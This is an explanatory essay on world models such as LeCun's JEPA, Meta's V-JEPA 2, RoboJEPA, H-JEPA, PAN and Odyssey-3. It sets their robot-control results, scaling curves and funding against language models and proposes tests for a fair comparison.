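World models also suffer from compounding errors, which Zidan and colleagues list among the field's persistent problems. To predict ten steps ahead, a world model must feed its own predictions back in, much as a language model does with its tokens. A robot can limit these errors by looking at the real scene after every movement. A programming agent does something similar when it runs its code and reads the error message.

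The game experiment in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* doesn't settle whether world models handle this better. Agents with a simulator won about 79% of the time and language models won 11%, but the agents had also trained in the simulator, so practice may explain part of the gap.

### Predicting without pixels

A network that tries to predict every pixel of a video faces a hopeless task. Nobody can say where each leaf on a windy tree will be in a second's time, and a network that averages the possibilities produces a blur. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, tries to predict only what is predictable. It has two main parts. An encoder $f$ turns a video frame $x_t$ into a representation, which is a list of numbers. A predictor $g$ takes that representation, and often an action $a_t$, and guesses the representation of the next frame. Training reduces the difference between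 the guess and what the encoder produces from the real next frame:

$$L=\big\|\,g(f(x_t),a_t)-f(x_{t+1})\,\big\|$$

A language model can give a probability to each of about a hundred thousand possible tokens, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Because these video models compare representations, their encoders can leave out a tree's leaves and keep the position of its trunk.

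This method can fail through collapse, in which the encoder gives every picture the same representation, making the predictions always correct but useless. Some developers prevent this by comparing each prediction with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Others add a penalty for representations that are too similar, or train the encoder first and then freeze it.

### What V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours

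Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, was the first large test of whether such a system could control a robot. Its encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video by learning to predict the representations of hidden parts of each clip. Meta then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including the arm's movements.

To carry out a task, the system searches for movements that should bring the scene closer to a goal:

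1. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a representation.
2. The program tries out hundreds of possible movements in imagination, using the predictor to estimate where each would lead.
3. It keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal, tries variations on them, and repeats this several times.
4. The robot makes the best movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

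Meta tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The arm always reached the target position when it had nothing to grasp. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. When people also supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, it moved the cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. The system took 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with about four minutes for a rival model that had to generate video.

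These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but the system needed a lot of help. Someone had to photograph the goal, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. V-JEPA 2 also did poorly on IntPhys 2, Meta's own test of physical understanding, which uses pairs of videos where one breaks a law of physics. People score nearly 100%, while V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance under many of the conditions.

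V-JEPA 2's million hours of video is more than sixty times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. If the amount of visual data explained why children understand the physical world, V-JEPA 2 should have done at least as well as a child. But children also choose where to look, handle objects and live among the same things for years, none of which internet clips offer. V-JEPA 2's results therefore weaken the argument from LeCun's first calculation, though they leave open whether a better method could learn more from the same video.

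### Bigger predictors

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computing power would help. They kept a newer version of the encoder fixed and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights. They used about 15,000 hours of training video covering twelve kinds of robot, and 6,692 of those hours also recorded the robots' actions.

The prediction error followed a curve,

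$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $E$ is the error that would remain however much the developers used, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion weights accurately predicted the errors of the two larger ones. Developers of video-trained models can therefore plan ahead with a scaling law, as developers of language models do.

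Easier skills also appeared before harder ones in simulated kitchens. Small models could move the robot's hand to a given position. Getting around an obstacle took at least ten times as much training, and no model trained with fewer than about $10^{22}$ operations could push an object toward a target.

On a real robot arm, the largest models did better than most of the smaller ones, but still failed often. The table gives success rates for the two largest and for two of Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action models.

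| Model | How people gave the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a contest. A photograph shows exactly where the object should end up, whereas a sentence leaves the robot to work that out. They suspect that π0.5 never lifted the object because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data, in which case the failure would be one of vocabulary rather than physics. The language-based models did best on the longest task, pick and place, which RoboJEPA had to plan from a single photograph of the final scene. V-JEPA 2's much higher score on a similar task depended on the extra photographs.

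The scaling curve should also worry LeCun, because its estimate of $E$ suggests that the largest models are already close to the lowest error they can reach with their current data and training. If so, this version of the alternative also has a limit that more computing power alone can't overcome. But the researchers lowered the estimated minimum error by training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, and by adding sharper images. The orbit-predicting network discussed earlier also improved more from changes in training than from scale.

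### Planning at several speeds

People planning a trip to Paris choose a train first, then a way to the station, and only then their physical movements. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans in this way. It stacks several JEPAs, and each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level plans toward the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the level beneath it. The lowest level chooses the movements.

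In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of attempts with an ordinary JEPA and in 73% with a three-level one, which also used less computing power to plan. The higher levels had learned the kind of abstraction LeCun hoped for. They represented the robot's position and left out the details of its leg movements, although nobody had specified which mattered.

Results were weaker elsewhere. When the task was to push or lift an object, the levels represented nearly the same things, apparently because everything in those scenes moves at similar speeds. The three-level system did badly on one pushing task. Zhang and colleagues blame the short recordings, which left it with only 58% as much training data as the single-level version. They also tried H-JEPA on videos of real robots, but they only compared plans on recorded data, and no robot carried out the plans.

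The paper's five authors all list AMI Labs, LeCun's company, as an affiliation. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) notes that earlier work by the company's researchers was mostly tied to previous employers such as Meta. It also counts RoboJEPA among AMI's achievements, but that research came out of Meta's laboratory. One of its senior authors has since joined AMI. According to French Tech Journal, a third October paper explains why predicting only the next representation fails for robot control, and proposes also training the model to infer which action led from one state to the next. H-JEPA needed such training to handle real robot videos.

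AMI's researchers are therefore finding and fixing weaknesses in the basic method. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported the theory behind JEPA's training target but found that current models are still brittle.

### Investors and demonstrations

Investors have put a lot of money into this research without waiting for a product. IBM reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion. The company has announced no product plans or timetable, and its co-founder Michael Rabbat says it is still at the research stage, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a Saudi news report that relays *TechCrunch*.

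The term "world model" also covers products with quite different purposes. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes models that generate three-dimensional scenes. Its first commercial product, Marble, turns source material into a lasting virtual world that users can download. In September the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the company for about $8.2 billion in shares (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). World Labs (2026) expects the sale to close by the end of the year. The price shows AMD expects such models to be valuable, perhaps for games and training robots, but it is not evidence that they reason better than language models.

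Odyssey-3, from a Californian startup that raised $310 million in June, generates worlds that users can move around in and change. The startup trained it on internet videos, physics simulators, and game recordings that included the players' key presses. Inc. Russia reports that the Pro version scored 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, which tests whether generated videos obey physics. That score came from a single run, with a selection method choosing one of eight videos for each problem, but the test's rules require four runs for a record. The fairer figure is 63.4, Odyssey-3's average over four runs without the selection.

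The company's most interesting claims have no independent support yet. It says that a system based on Odyssey-3 controlled several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations and recovered from failed grasps, although the demonstrations contained no such recoveries. It also says that a controller trained on about two hours of one video game could play another without further training. If outsiders confirmed them, these results would be good evidence that a model trained on video can learn new skills from little practice. Users can't check the robot claims with the public preview, which only generates worlds.

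### Systems that use both

Several developers now combine language models and world models. Meta connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size on several tests. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, released in June 2026, has one part that reasons by predicting tokens and another that generates images, video and actions.

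PAN 2, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, goes further in this direction. A user gives it a scene and describes an action in words, and it produces a video of what might happen. It first predicts how an internal representation of the scene will change, then turns that prediction into video. *PAN* (2025) describes the university's original version, in which a language model that could also read images made this prediction. The model could therefore draw on what people have written about breaking glass as well as on videos of it.

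PAN's designers disagree with LeCun about whether a world model should predict pixels. Because their system reconstructs what a camera would see, they can check its predictions against real events. A JEPA predicts its own representation of a scene, so its prediction can be right even when the representation omits something important. The disadvantage of PAN's approach is that it has to use computing power to predict details such as the movement of leaves.

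Eric Xing, the university's president, defends world models with an argument close to LeCun's. According to WAM (2026), the United Arab Emirates' news agency, he said that written knowledge isn't enough for practical skills, just as nobody learns to swim from theory alone. But PAN's design suggests that he considers written knowledge a good foundation. If it is, language models are a step toward the systems LeCun wants, even if they aren't enough on their own.

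WAM also reports that PAN 2 did well on tests of six abilities, such as keeping track of objects and respecting causes, but gives no scores. The university has published the video model's weights and all the code, so others can test these claims. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark from the same researchers, argues that most existing tests reward realistic pictures and correct next steps. It instead tests whether a model can follow instructions over several steps and simulate how different actions lead to different outcomes. These are better tests, but a benchmark may favour its developers' own design.

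World models could also help language models while remaining separate from them, by providing simulated environments, such as kitchens, where they can practice tasks. Language models have lacked such environments. Odyssey has shown an agent that receives a task in ordinary language and learns by trying it in a generated world. But an agent trained this way could also learn the generator's mistakes. For example, if eggs never burn in the simulation, the agent would not learn to take them off the heat in time.

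### One kind of model or two

Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that the contrast between language models and world models is mistaken, because a language model is already a very restricted world model. He defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how each action changes the state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the rule is that the token appears at the end of the text.

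This is correct by the definition but proves little, because the rule that adding a token makes a text one token longer contains no information about kitchens or planets. Dubois concedes that everything interesting happens in choosing the token, so he relies on experiments such as Othello-GPT. He says LeCun confuses what a network produces with what it represents inside when LeCun complains that language models predict words and not states.

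His second argument is more useful. He arranges training methods in a line, from predicting one token at a time to JEPA:

| What the model learns to predict | What it can learn from |
|---|---|
| The next token | Internet text |
| Several tokens at once | Internet text |
| A summary of the text to come | Internet text, lightly processed |
| Its own next internal state | Internet text |
| The representation of what a camera will show after an action | Recordings of actions and their results |

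Researchers have built models at every point on this line, so a company could move away from predicting single tokens without giving up its text or its networks. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA also use transformers, the same type of network that language models use, and cut video into small patches that the transformer can process much like tokens.

The difficulty comes at the last step, which Dubois describes as a cliff. He estimates that developers have about $10^{13}$ tokens of text but only about $10^9$ recorded examples of an action and its result. The comparison exaggerates the shortage, because one recorded action with video contains far more information than one token. V-JEPA 2 also showed that a model can learn mostly from ordinary video, with only a few dozen hours of recorded actions. Even so, recording robots' actions is slow and very expensive, and RoboJEPA seems to be approaching the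 limit of what it can learn from its current recordings.

Placing methods along a line also doesn't show that a model trained with one can be developed further with the next. Dubois suggests that a model trained at one point would be a natural start for the next, but V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA started from video instead of from a language model. PAN comes closer to testing his suggestion because its predictor started with a language model's weights. Its developers could strengthen the case by also training the same predictor from scratch and measuring how much worse it performs.

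### What would put the alternative ahead

So far, no published result shows that models trained on video have overtaken language models, even in robotics. RoboJEPA succeeded in 27% of pick-and-place attempts, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at such tasks in tests published the same month. The robots, objects and rules differed, and Astra is presumably a far larger and more expensive model, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

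A fair comparison would use the same robots, hours of recorded practice, computing power and description of the goal for both kinds of model. Outsiders would score them in homes that were not in either model's training data. The video-trained model would be ahead if it learned new tasks from much less practice, or if it kept improving at a scale where the language-based model had stopped. A system that combined the two should be tested as well. If it beat both, and got much worse without its language model, LeCun would be right that text is not enough but wrong to call language models a dead end.

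To support his larger claim about superintelligence, a video-trained system would have to do better than language models at intellectual work that depends on understanding physical things, not just succeed with robots. Engineers could test this by showing both systems the same unfamiliar machine, without a manual, and asking each to predict how the machine will fail and how to redesign it. The JEPA systems described here can't yet take this test because they choose movements and don't produce designs.

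LeCun's example of the learner driver suggests another test. If a model trained on video learned to drive safely in an unfamiliar city after twenty hours of practice in a car, and a language model given the same practice did not, that would be strong evidence that watching the world teaches something that reading doesn't. The video model would also have shown the kind of fast learning that Sutskever thinks current systems lack.
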